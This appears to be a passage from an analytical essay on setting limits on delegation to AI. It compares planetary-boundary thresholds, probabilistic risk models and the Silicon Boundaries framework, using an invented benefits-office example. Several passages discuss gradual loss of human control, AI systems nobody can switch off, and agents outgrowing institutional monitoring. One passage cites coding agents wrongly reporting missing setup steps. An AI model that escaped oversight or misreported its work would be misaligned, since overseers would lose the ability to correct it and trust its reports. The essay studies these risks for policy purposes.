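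Even people who like the framework should take the criticism about policy seriously. A government that believes nature is safe up to a limit can treat everything below the limit as room to use up. Once past the limit, it may decide that there is little left to protect. Both conclusions would be wrong if harm actually rises smoothly.

Rockström, Richardson and two colleagues replied in the same journal that year, arguing mainly that Montoya and colleagues had attacked a claim the framework doesn't make. They said a planetary boundary is a precautionary limit, and setting one for biodiversity doesn't assume that a global tipping point exists. Rockström and colleagues repeated this in 2024, writing that boundaries "are not synonyms for thresholds or tipping points".

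They are right about the record, since the 2009 version already included processes without a known global threshold. But readers had some excuse for misunderstanding. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* (2017), a field study that does not dispute the framework, describes planetary boundaries as depending on the existence of ecological thresholds. Even Sakschewski and colleagues, in the glossary of the yearly assessment, mistakenly define boundaries as "the thresholds that keep life on Earth within a safe operating zone".

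The reply also doesn't answer the objection that the limit is arbitrary. When scientists suspect a threshold, as they do for the polar ice sheets, they have a reason to set the limit short of it. If the change is gradual and has no threshold, its shape alone gives no reason to choose one limit over another.

People often set limits on risks that rise gradually, without a clear threshold. A driver's risk of crashing rises with every drink, and there is no specific amount of alcohol at which driving suddenly becomes dangerous. In 2014 Scotland cut its legal limit from 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept 80. Both limits deter drunk driving. The two governments could read the same research and still choose different limits, because they had to decide how much risk to accept and how much inconvenience to impose to reduce it.

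Rockström and colleagues (2024) describe it as a fundamental property of the planetary boundaries framework that scientists set boundaries on purely biophysical grounds, without considering human needs or what is feasible. That rules out the obvious way to choose a point on a smooth curve, which would be to weigh the harm from lost plant growth against the benefit of food. Scientists could instead keep the boundary within the Holocene range, but Richardson and colleagues set most boundaries outside that range, arguing that the Earth can absorb some disturbance. For plant growth, they don't show that it can absorb 10% and no more. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that the boundary invents a tipping point, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is 10%.

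### What makes such a limit useful

A limit set without a known threshold can still be useful if more pressure reliably means more harm, people can measure the pressure well enough, and they can give a reason for the margin they have chosen.

The link to harm has to be monotonic, meaning that harm never falls as the pressure rises over the range that matters. Otherwise, moving towards the safe side could make things worse. Extinctions easily meet this condition. HANPP mostly does, with some exceptions. For example, fertiliser lets farmers take the same harvest from less land, which can lower the share of plant growth they appropriate while sending more nitrogen into rivers. The separate boundary for nitrogen covers some of that harm. This condition was the Biodiversity Intactness Index's greatest problem, because nobody could show how a decline in the index affected the Earth as a whole.

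How accurate the measurement must be depends on the decision. Neither biosphere variable is measured precisely, but every recent estimate puts both well past their boundaries, so the errors don't affect whether people should reduce the pressure on the biosphere. They do affect whether function is in the high-risk zone, and they would make it risky to tie a law or a penalty to a change of two or three points. A fall from 30% to 21% that reflected no real change in the biosphere would make a policy look very successful.

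The justification for the margin is the weakest part of the biosphere limits. Ten times the natural extinction rate is at least a rule that people can state and criticise. The 10% limit for plant growth is based on little more than the judgement that 30% is far too much. Without a known threshold, the margin needs another justification, such as how much harm people will accept, how far conditions have varied in the past, or how much damage people could still repair.

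The last of these may suit delegation best. Suppose the benefits office from earlier limits how many refusals its AI system may issue each month without a caseworker reading the file. Each unread refusal could contain an unnoticed mistake, so more of them means more risk to claimants. The office can count them, provided it doesn't treat a signed file as one that someone has read. It could base the limit on how many refusals its staff could reread before the appeal deadline if the system turned out to be faulty. Ten caseworkers who each reread 15 files a day for 20 working days could reread 3,000, so that would be the limit. No particular harm would begin just above 3,000, but the office could explain the number, and a critic who thought it too high could dispute the deadline or the number of caseworkers.

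## Limits on cumulative pressure compared with event probabilities

The benefits office can defend its limit of 3,000 unread refusals a month, but it can't say how likely a disaster is while it stays under that limit. An insurer covering the office would start with that likelihood, asking what could go wrong, how often it might happen and what it would cost. Much of the formal work on severe AI risk takes this approach, which grew out of nuclear and aerospace engineering.

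### What goes in and what comes out

An event-based model needs a defined event, a probability and a severity. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk as harm from a particular sequence of events. They multiply how often the sequence starts by the probability that it runs to the end and by the size of the resulting harm. So far they have mostly applied this method to cyberattacks, with the harm measured in dollars.

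The benefits office could do the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that it installs four software updates a year, one update in a hundred has a fault that wrongly stops payments, and staff miss half of these faults. The chance of an accident is then about 4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2% a year. If an accident costs £500,000 to put right, the expected loss is about £10,000 a year, which the office can compare with the cost of better testing. If the 2% stays constant and each year is independent, the chance of at least one accident in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

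A boundary method compares the current state with a reference and a limit to determine which zone it is in. Suppose the staff left 10% of files unread when the AI system arrived, the office set its boundary at 40%, and they now leave 70% unread. The formula that scientists use for CO2 puts the office's position at (70 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10) = 2, which means it has moved twice as far from its starting point as the boundary allows. This doesn't show how likely an accident is or how much harm it would do, but the office can calculate it without deciding which accident to worry about.

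Limits on cumulative pressure and estimates of event probabilities can each miss risks that the other would reveal. For example, an office whose staff read 90% of its files is well inside the boundary but could still install a faulty update tomorrow.

### A decline without an accident

Suppose the staff read 90% of files at the start and four percentage points fewer each year, so that after 20 years they read 10%. By luck, no faulty update ever gets through. With no accidents on record, an analyst who still assumes that staff miss half of all faults will put the yearly risk at 2%, the same as at the start, even though staff now read far fewer files.

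A more careful analyst would revise that assumption. If the staff now miss 95% of faults, the risk rises to 3.8% a year. But the decline then counts only to the extent that it makes this accident more likely. The office has also lost most of the people who could judge a claim, and claimants may have nobody competent to appeal to. The model leaves out both problems because it covers only faulty updates.

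The analyst could add more events, but would have to think of them first. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review of the field that drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the classical methods assume engineers can list the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. The methods also struggle with feedback loops. A standard Bayesian network, a diagram of how factors influence one another with probabilities attached, can't contain a loop without extensions. The gradual disempowerment argument relies on loops, such as the one between AI companies' wealth and their lobbying.

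*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has a broader scope, mapping direct and indirect pathways by which AI could harm society. Assessors rate the harms in bands of severity and likelihood. Bands suit harms that nobody can estimate precisely, but assessors still need to specify the outcome whose likelihood they are rating.

People who build event-based models mostly acknowledge this gap. Murray and colleagues don't claim their method applies to diffuse risks such as labour market disruption, and Jackson and colleagues put labour displacement outside their scope. The gap matters more once lawmakers adopt the same definitions. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A slow decline in human review might never cause such an event.

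Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call the wider problem "trajectory neglect". They imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is kind and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over months, though, the answers could make it harder for the person to consider any other view. Even a reviewer who noticed this change would struggle to show that the assistant had caused it, because lonely people may also use assistants more.

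Li and colleagues add that a change in the user isn't necessarily harmful, since good advice changes people too. Researchers still need to name an adverse outcome and show that AI use contributes to it. The same applies to anyone who wants a boundary on delegation. A fall in the share of files that people read is a warning only if there is some reason to think their reading does good.

### Fitting gradual loss of control into a pathway

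Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, made a serious attempt to put gradual loss of control into event form. Chin took six catastrophic risks and gave each a hazard, an event and a consequence. Four of them show how the event becomes harder to pin down:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | A model with the relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
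| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-hungry data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | A destabilised geopolitical environment | Could be almost anything | Conflict and war |

A pathogen is released at a particular time and place, but "AI displaces human labour" describes something that might happen in thousands of firms over many years, and no one could say which day it occurred. Chin concedes that gradual loss of control has no single defining event, and describes the environmental risk as a continuous process.

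The pathway is still useful because it shows where people could intervene. It runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs and to people who can't afford what they need to survive. Chin observes that intervening at the start would be hard because almost everyone wants capable AI, so most of the effort would have to go into managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

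Chin's pathway includes no probabilities or severities, so it can't be used to estimate risk. It follows the economy but leaves out most of what Kulveit and colleagues say about states and culture weakening along with it. It also leaves out their milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence.

Chin's historical parallel is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value. Traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms, so the crash is a good example of slow delegation leading to a sudden accident. It is a weaker parallel for a society that loses control without a crash.

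The later paper *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) moves further from treating loss of control as a single event. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can have control at one level and lack it at another, and they can lose it without any AI gaining it. Loss of control is then a matter of degree, better described as a measured state than as a yes-or-no event.

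Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the language of probability and make room for the slow case. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They then split the total risk in two:

existential risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Q is the probability that people avoid all three outcomes after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The last term can include gradual disempowerment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, that Q is 80%, and that the chance of a permanent loss of influence without a catastrophe is 3%. The total is then 1% plus 3%, or 4%. An analyst who looked only at catastrophes would in effect assume that the last term is zero, and would miss three quarters of the total.

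Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how much influence people have now from the probability that they will keep it or regain it. If the benefits office reads few files today but could rehire its old caseworkers within months, it has little control now but a good chance of regaining it. Ten years later the caseworkers may have retired, and the chance of recovery could have collapsed even though the office still reads the same share of files. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no numbers to either quantity. They also warn that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, so a permanent loss would be hard to confirm.

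### Letting the yearly risk depend on the pressure

The two methods can be combined by letting the rate of catastrophic events depend on a control variable. The 2% calculation assumed the same risk every year, as some more elaborate models do. *Dark Speculation* (2025), for example, models catastrophic loss using the number of events and the size of each, and assumes that events occur at a constant rate.

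Call the control variable x, and let h(x) be the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens if it hasn't happened yet. Over a very short time dt, the chance of getting through safely is 1 − h(x)dt. Multiplying these chances over the whole period gives the probability of no event, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one:

P = 1 − exp(−∫h(x(t))dt)

With a constant hazard of 0.02 for 20 years, the integral is 0.4 and P is 33%, as before. A hazard that grows with pressure could be written as h = 0.001·e^(5x), where x is 0 at the reference state and 1 at some very high level of delegation. The numbers are invented and the formula only illustrates the calculation, since nobody has measured h for delegation.

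| Path of x over 20 years | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| Held at 0 | 2% |
| Held at 0.3 | 9% |
| Held at 0.5 | 22% |
| Rising evenly from 0 to 1 | 45% |

The rising path has the same average pressure as the path held at 0.5 but about twice the risk, because the hazard grows fastest when pressure is high. A society on the rising path would have a 96% chance of getting through the first ten years without an event. If it did, its chance of an event in the next ten years would be about 42%, even though it might reasonably have concluded from the first ten that delegation was safe.

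The result is very sensitive to the invented exponent. With 3 in place of 5, the rising path gives a 12% chance of an accident over 20 years, and with 7 it gives 96%. But over the first ten years, the three exponents give about 2%, 4% and 9%. A decade without an accident would do little to show which exponent was right, so people could not safely wait for experience to reveal the shape of h.

Climate economists have built models of this kind with a real control variable. *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy* (Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, 2015) sets the hazard of a tipping event at 0.25% a year for each degree of warming since 2000, so 2°C of warming gives a hazard of 0.5% a year. In the model, the cumulative probability of tipping is about 2.5% by 2050, 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200. The paper assumes that the event would eventually cut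 world output by 10%, and finds that this risk raises the optimal present-day carbon tax by about half.

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek later modeled five tipping points that affect one another in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*. For instance, if the Greenland ice sheet tips, the Atlantic current becomes more likely to tip. In the model, the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 was 46% under the baseline policy and 11% under the model's recommended policy.

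The hazards in both models come from a survey of experts, so they are informed judgements rather than direct measurements. Those experts had physical models and a long record of past climates to draw on, but experts on delegation would have much less.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a hazard for delegation, though only within single work sessions. It uses logs of AI coding agents to estimate how often they make mistakes, such as looking for a file in the wrong place or wrongly reporting that a setup step is missing. Taking recent mistakes into account improved the predictions in 78 sessions held back for testing. This suggests that mistakes cluster, so the hazard may depend on recent history as well as on x. However, the paper assumes that human checking makes further mistakes less likely. It doesn't measure the size of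 that effect, which is the part of h that a limit on delegation would most need.

### Baum and Handoh's proposal

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, and Itsuki Handoh, who worked on the phosphorus cycle, proposed joining the two traditions in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (2014), well before anyone suggested boundaries for AI. They noted that researchers on planetary boundaries deal with uncertainty by keeping a safe distance from thresholds, while researchers on catastrophic risk try to lower the overall probability of disaster. They combined the two in what they called probabilistic thresholds, which aim to reduce the probability of crossing a threshold.

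*Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2014) uses CO2 to show how a limit on cumulative pressure relates to the probability of an event. Staying at 350 ppm gives only some probability that the ice sheets will survive. Baum and Handoh therefore want policymakers to choose an acceptable probability first and calculate the boundary from it.

Under the invented hazard above, the limit on x is about 0.33 if people will accept a 10% chance of an event over 20 years. If they will accept only 5%, the limit falls to about 0.19. A target of 1% is impossible because the risk is already 2% when x is 0. This method makes the value judgement explicit, which the 10% limit on plant growth does not. But it needs a usable estimate of h, and without one the calculated boundary would look more scientific than it was.

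Baum and Handoh also proposed a boundary for human systems. Crossing it risks a catastrophe for humanity, whereas crossing the environmental boundary risks one for nature. Their example is phosphorus. Fertiliser washed into the sea could eventually deplete its oxygen and kill much of its life, but this probably couldn't happen for thousands of years, and Baum thinks civilisation might cope even with the complete loss of seafood. Phosphorus pollution could therefore be far past the environmental boundary but well inside the human one.

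Baum and Handoh measure the state of each system by its wellbeing. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence but remain well off, so a human-system boundary based on wellbeing would miss that loss. A limit on delegation would have to track influence separately.

Their proposal doesn't seem to have brought the two fields together. A later paper, *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, reports that the two literatures still tend not to engage with each other. In economics, *A Welfare Economic Approach to Planetary Boundaries* addresses the same gap by trying to unite cost-benefit analysis, used to set a limit by weighing harm against benefit, with cost-effectiveness analysis, used to find the cheapest way to meet a given limit.

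### Comparing costs and acting early

Probabilities are most useful when people have to choose between expensive options. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An engineer can decide whether a plane needs another backup system much more easily with that figure than with a zone of increasing risk.

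People can also check probabilities against what happens. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, reviewers know that something is wrong with the model. This check works well for common accidents but badly for rare ones. If a thousand benefits offices each had a 2% yearly risk of an accident, about 20 would have one every year, and people would soon notice a bad estimate. A single office has a 67% chance of no accident in 20 years if its yearly risk is 2%, and an 82% chance if it is 1%, so a clean record barely distinguishes the two. A permanent loss of human influence could happen only once, and a better forecast would be of little use afterwards.

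Weighing costs can also favour more delegation. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, a learned policy determined when a person should take over from an AI, balancing the risk of incidents against the cost of supervision. When they raised the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its normal level, the share of time under human control fell from 76% to 14% in runs that began with the AI in charge, and incidents increased. The policy worked as intended, since human control had become expensive relative to the harm it prevented. But if AI keeps getting cheaper and people don't, a government that sets oversight this way could keep reducing it, and each reduction would pass a cost-benefit test. A boundary wouldn't move just because staying within it had become more expensive.

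Boundaries also let people act before they can define the event they want to prevent. Regulators can require testing of synthetic chemicals without predicting which one will cause a disaster, and an office can limit unread refusals without knowing how its AI system might fail. This matters most if the harm is a gradual decline rather than a single event. The hazard formula gives the probability of an event, so it can describe delegation that leads to a crash but not a decline that never causes one.

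The drawback of a boundary is that it doesn't show how much risk remains below it. With the invented hazard, someone could set the boundary at 0.3 and describe everything below it as safe, but holding x at that limit would give a 9% chance of an event over 20 years and 36% over a century. A real boundary on delegation would also leave some risk, and nobody could yet say how much. Whoever set it would have to justify it another way, as the benefits office did with its limit on unread refusals.

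## Proposals for a safe operating space for AI

A limit on how much a whole society delegates to AI has to cover far more than the refusals that go unread in one office. The people setting it have to decide what kind of limit they want before they can choose a number.

Jakob Thomä, co-founder of Theia Finance Labs, and Ben Caldecott, director of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, developed Silicon Boundaries in September 2025 and launched it in March 2026. Both had spent their careers in sustainable finance, working out what environmental limits mean for markets and policy, and they wrote much of the new work for investors too. This helps explain why they pay so much attention to who would lose money if societies limited AI.

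### What counts as a Silicon Boundary

The starting point is that societies can function only if people trust one another to some degree, institutions work, and most people have a place in the economy and are healthy enough to take part. A Silicon Boundary is the threshold beyond which AI and related technologies contribute more to societal instability than they bring in benefits. The related technologies include social media, robots, quantum computers and time spent on screens, because all of them depend on computing power.

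In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Caldecott describes a boundary both as the point at which AI "begins to erode one of these preconditions" and as the point where its harms start to outweigh its benefits. These could be quite different points, because AI might begin to wear down trust while still doing far more good than harm overall. The first definition is closer to a planetary boundary because it concerns the condition that people want to protect. The programme currently uses the second.

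Version 0.1 of the framework has nine categories:

| Category | Some of the harms it covers |
|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | Fake media; AI agents that pose as people |
| Social cohesion and connectedness | Loneliness; polarisation |
| Political stability | Targeted manipulation; loss of control over AI that runs influence campaigns |
| Economic participation and distributional stability | Lost jobs; markets that a few firms dominate |
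| Physical and mental health | Compulsive use; medical errors by AI |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | Autonomous weapons; more AI agents than institutions can monitor |
| Financial stability and capital misallocation | Overinvestment in computing; algorithms that all trade the same way |
| Rights, consent and human dignity | Mass surveillance; loss of human agency; systems that nobody can switch off |
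| Environmental sustainability | Energy and water for data centres; electronic waste |

The launch report listed "over thirty" individual boundaries within these categories. The programme's web page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, now lists 45. Most of the entries in the launch report name a harm, such as loneliness, rather than a measurable quantity. The programme has chosen its processes but, unlike the scientists who set the CO2 limit, has not yet settled on control variables, reference states or limits.

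### Computing power in the role of carbon

Thomä and Caldecott give computing power the role that carbon has in climate policy. They borrow from the "carbon bubble" argument that investors overvalue fossil fuel companies because these companies own more coal, oil and gas than anyone can burn within a climate target. One of their charts shows a budget of 886 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2000 to 2050, consistent with 2°C of warming. From 2011 only 565 billion tonnes remained, and the world's fossil fuel reserves held several times that amount. If governments enforced the budget, most of the reserves would lose their value.

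The same could happen to data centres. Thomä and Caldecott cite an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on them between 2025 and 2028. If societies then restricted AI to protect themselves, some of that capacity would stand idle. Thomä and Caldecott call this risk the Silicon Bubble.

However, the comparison is incomplete. In another of their diagrams, a line runs from carbon through global warming to a limit of 1.5°C. The matching line for silicon starts from screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power, but ends in question marks instead of a limit.

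Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that computing power is a worse measure than carbon. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but the effect of computing power depends on what people use it for, who controls it, what alternatives they have, how governments regulate it and how society responds. The right limit may also differ between personal and public uses, so it could make sense to restrict computing for entertainment while letting hospitals use more.

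Computing power is an even weaker measure of delegation. The system in the benefits office uses the same amount to draft a refusal whether a caseworker studies the draft, signs it unread or never sees it. A fixed cap on computing power might slow delegation, but it would allow more decisions every year as models become more efficient.

The programme also has four scenarios, modelled on those central banks use for climate risk. They combine transition risk, the chance that AI investments lose value, with societal risk, the chance that AI pushes society past its boundaries.

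| Scenario | Transition risk | Societal risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldilocks | Low | Low | AI does some harm, but the benefits more than make up for it |
| Luddite | High | Low | Regulation, consumer backlash and poor economics hold AI back |
| Gilded Cage | Low | High | AI does serious harm, technology contains the fallout, and a two-tier economy emerges |
| Icarus | High | High | Unrestrained deployment ends in systems collapse, and investors lose as well |

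Thomä and Caldecott do not assign probabilities to these outcomes, but they say Goldilocks is unlikely without effort from governments, companies and the public.

Gilded Cage is the scenario closest to gradual disempowerment, and share prices would give little warning of it because technology companies would keep their value. It also shows a problem with defining the boundaries by instability. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable but have no influence, and their society could be very stable. It would cross a Silicon Boundary only if the loss of human agency counted as a harm in itself.

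### A lower edge, and limits that move

A planetary boundary sets only an upper limit on pressure, since nobody has to emit CO2 or clear forests to keep the Earth stable. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group now describes the safe operating space for AI as a band with an upper and a lower edge. Above the band, AI use exceeds what society can absorb. Below it, people miss out on benefits, and capital built for greater use is stranded. The launch report mentioned missed opportunities but had no lower edge.

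Using too little AI can mean missing real benefits. If a hospital refuses an AI system that would have found tumours earlier, some patients will die who could have lived. Stranded capital is a different kind of loss. The owner of an idle data centre loses money because somebody built too much, and it is odd to describe that as society using too little AI. If stranded capital counted towards the lower edge of the safe space, companies could raise that edge by building more data centres, and a country could drop out of the safe space without changing its use of AI.

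Crossing the lower edge is also easier to recover from than crossing the upper one. A benefits office whose caseworkers decide every claim may be slow and expensive, but it can bring in AI next year. An office that has delegated everything may have no one left who could take the work back. This difference doesn't help the hospital's patients, but it is a reason to be stricter about the upper edge than the lower one.

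Silicon Boundaries also differ from planetary boundaries in that they can move. Thomä said at the launch that with climate "the physics does not negotiate", whereas Silicon Boundaries depend on how people deploy the technology and what safeguards they have. According to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, societies can push the boundaries outwards through stronger regulation, better digital literacy, robust institutions and real-world alternatives to life on screens. Weak institutions bring them closer, as does technology designed to exploit people's vulnerabilities.

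The benefits office's limit already works like this. Ten caseworkers could reread 3,000 refusals before the appeal deadline. With fifteen the limit would be 4,500, and with five it would be 1,500. If the office issued 2,500 unread refusals a month and let half of its ten caseworkers go, it would cross its limit without delegating anything more. If staff leave because AI has taken over their work, the limit falls as delegation rises.

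Earth-system scientists know about such effects, such as that of warming on the Amazon, but their yearly assessment keeps each boundary fixed. A moving limit is more realistic, though it also gives a good deal of power to whoever judges how strong the safeguards are.

### The boundaries that concern delegation

Three entries in Thomä and Caldecott's list directly concern delegation. One is the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, "beyond the capacity of human institutions to monitor, govern, or contain". Like the office's limit, this entry compares how much there is to check with how much people can check. Both are hard to measure, because a program can start a hundred agents and shut them down within minutes, and an institution's capacity depends on how thoroughly its inspectors work as well as on how many it has.

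Another proposed boundary concerns systems that nobody can switch off. Most of the examples are technical, such as agents embedded in a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single owner controls. People could see such a system doing harm and still be unable to recall or correct it. A limit of zero would be possible, as it is for untested chemicals, because an inspector can often tell whether a system has an off switch.

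But a check for an off switch would miss systems that have one nobody dares to use. If a benefits office has no caseworkers left, switching off its AI would stop payments to thousands of families. In organisations that delegate heavily, this kind of dependence is probably much more common than software on a blockchain.

The third entry, the "loss of meaningful human agency in consequential decisions", comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It is also the hardest to define, because it depends on what counts as "meaningful". A caseworker who signs two hundred drafts a day formally makes each decision but may have little real influence over it.

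Thomä and Caldecott list the spread of agents under security and the other two entries under rights. Related items appear in other categories, such as the declining autonomy of doctors under health, but delegation has no category of its own. A government that handed more of its decisions to AI could add a little pressure in four or five categories, and an assessor who reviewed them one at a time might not notice the common cause.

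### Assessing one company

The most detailed use of the framework so far is *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026), which assesses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ahead of its stock market listing. It reports that Anthropic's business directly affects 20 of the 45 boundaries. The company's record may ease pressure on 4 of these, may add pressure on 8, and is mixed on the other 8.

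These are judgements based on documents. In a companion piece, *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) called an earlier version a "draft reading of the public record". That record included the registration statement Anthropic had filed three days before.

The assessment distinguishes a company's effect on how much AI society uses from its effect on how much AI society can absorb. Anthropic's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance may help keep use within the safe space. Its call for industry-wide limits on the pace of AI development may also help, if others adopt them. But the company has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity, which gives it an incentive to increase use to fill that capacity. It also sells agents that could displace workers faster than those workers find new jobs.

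On what society can absorb, Caldecott credits Anthropic with letting two outside evaluators, METR and SecureBio, publish their findings without its approval, although it can require redactions. Anthropic also publishes accounts of incidents that regulators can act on. However, customers and governments are coming to depend on a few firms, and some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors or lenders, so trouble at one company could cause losses at others.

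This gives an investor a useful list of things to ask the company about. The totals are much less informative because the boundaries aren't equally important. Making biological weapons harder to build surely matters more than reducing visits to publishers' websites, so subtracting the 4 from the 8 doesn't show that Anthropic does more harm than good. The totals also depend on how finely the list is divided. If one of the eight harmful entries were split in two, the company would touch 21 of 46 boundaries and look slightly worse, even though its conduct hadn't changed.

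The count also cannot show whether society is near any of the 20 boundaries. Added pressure matters much more if society has already crossed a boundary than if the boundary is far away. For CO2, scientists can compare a company's emissions with a global budget. One item in the assessment would allow this comparison. A gas-engine campus in West Virginia, reportedly for Anthropic, has a proposed permit for potential emissions of about 11 million tons of CO2-equivalent a year. That figure can be added to emissions from elsewhere, but nobody can yet calculate a similar total for agents that act beyond oversight.

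The counts also don't show what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic turns down surveillance work and a rival takes it, total surveillance may not fall. Caldecott and Thomä plan to assess other companies, and if they apply the same rules to all of them, the counts would at least show how the companies differ.

### A break-even point and a precautionary limit

None of the 45 boundaries has a numerical threshold, whereas the planetary boundaries framework gave figures for seven of its nine processes when it first appeared. Thomä and Caldecott do estimate the size of some harms. For instance, they put the cost of mental ill health at about 2% of US GDP and say that AI could raise unemployment rates by 5–10% in a pessimistic scenario. But these estimates don't give the level of AI use at which the harm begins, which a boundary needs.

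Without that level, claims about how close society is to a boundary are hard to interpret. In a summit brochure, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group (2026) wrote that AI deployment "is approaching thresholds". The launch report said that society may already have crossed some. Both could be right about different boundaries, but nobody can currently show that either is wrong.

The other difficulty comes from the definition, and more numbers wouldn't solve it. The definition puts the limit where harms begin to outweigh benefits, and by then the damage has already cancelled out the gains. A planetary boundary is set earlier, at the safe end of the range in which serious change might begin.

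Suppose, with invented figures, that using an amount *x* of AI brings benefits of 10*x* and harms of *x*². The net benefit is 10*x* − *x*². It peaks at 25 when *x* = 5 and falls to zero when *x* = 10, where benefits and harms are both 100. If the boundary is at 10, society would still count as safe when using twice the best amount of AI and getting no net benefit from it.

A precautionary version would also allow for uncertainty. If the costs could be anywhere from 0.8*x*² to 1.6*x*², the break-even point lies between 6.25 and 12.5. Following the practice for CO2, scientists would set the limit no higher than 6.25.

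On a more favourable reading, when Caldecott says that costs "start to outweigh" benefits, he may mean the costs and benefits of each additional use of AI. In the example, the costs of additional use exceed its benefits once *x* passes 5, so the boundary would be at the best level of use. That would be a far more sensible place for it, though it would still leave no safety margin.

On either reading, the limit rises when AI becomes more useful. If the benefits double to 20*x*, the break-even point moves from 10 to 20, where the harm is 400 instead of 100. That increase may be acceptable for harms that money can compensate, but it is much harder to accept for a permanent loss of influence, since people who had lost it couldn't reverse the decision if they came to regret it.

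Weighing harms against benefits at least gives a reason to choose one point on a smooth curve over another, whereas there is little to support setting the limit on plant growth at exactly 10%.

Thomä and Caldecott answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that unsettled science doesn't mean the boundaries don't exist, and that the stakes are too high to wait and see. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to postpone the subject. Earth-system scientists likewise put chemical pollution on their list of boundaries years before they could set a limit for it. But the argument supports a precautionary limit, and a break-even point isn't precautionary.

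They promised to fill the gaps with definitions and thresholds in version 1, and the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group describes a three-year programme with six strands. One covers indicators and expert scoring, another traces how AI causes particular harms and tries to quantify the risk, and the rest deal with scenarios, the labour market, tools for investors and public policy.

Climate economists also relied on experts to estimate the hazard of tipping points, but those experts were estimating something physical. Experts who score a break-even point must judge both how much harm AI does and how much that harm matters compared with the benefits. Two experts could agree on every fact and still give different scores, so the programme would learn more by asking the two questions separately.

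### AI and the Doughnut

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the break-even problem by not adding up costs and benefits. Instead, it uses the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. The inner ring is a social foundation, the minimum people need in areas such as health and education, and the outer ring is an ecological ceiling made up of the planetary boundaries. In the space between them, everyone has enough and the Earth stays stable.

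Unlike the lower edge in Silicon Boundaries, the Doughnut's lower edge is a minimum standard for people's lives. A society that met it without any AI would be safe.

O'Neill and colleagues compare a hypothetical AI scenario with the state of the world in 2022. In the scenario, AI improves health, education, access to energy and connectivity, but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It eases pressure from land clearing and nutrient pollution but adds to climate change and water use. O'Neill and colleagues chose these effects to illustrate their method, so the scenario is not a forecast. They suggest that existing economic models, which already include social and environmental variables, could produce actual forecasts.

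The rule they apply to the diagram is satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. The standards can't replace one another, so better health doesn't make up for a breakdown in social cohesion. Under a break-even rule, a large enough gain in one area could justify any loss in another. But satisficing gives no guidance when a society can't meet every standard at once, which is the whole world's situation now.

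They argue more broadly that AI will be hard to align with human wellbeing while the economy that produces it aims at endless growth. Their claim that developers in such an economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal is unconvincing, because they don't show how an economy's aims would become a model's own. The argument is more convincing for companies, which do compete for growth and may neglect safety as a result.

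The proposals would limit AI in two main ways. The first is to cap resources, including the energy that data centres use and the computing power available to AI. Governments could measure both with existing methods. Such caps would limit environmental damage, but they have the same weakness as Thomä and Caldecott's use of computing power, because they don't measure who makes the decisions.

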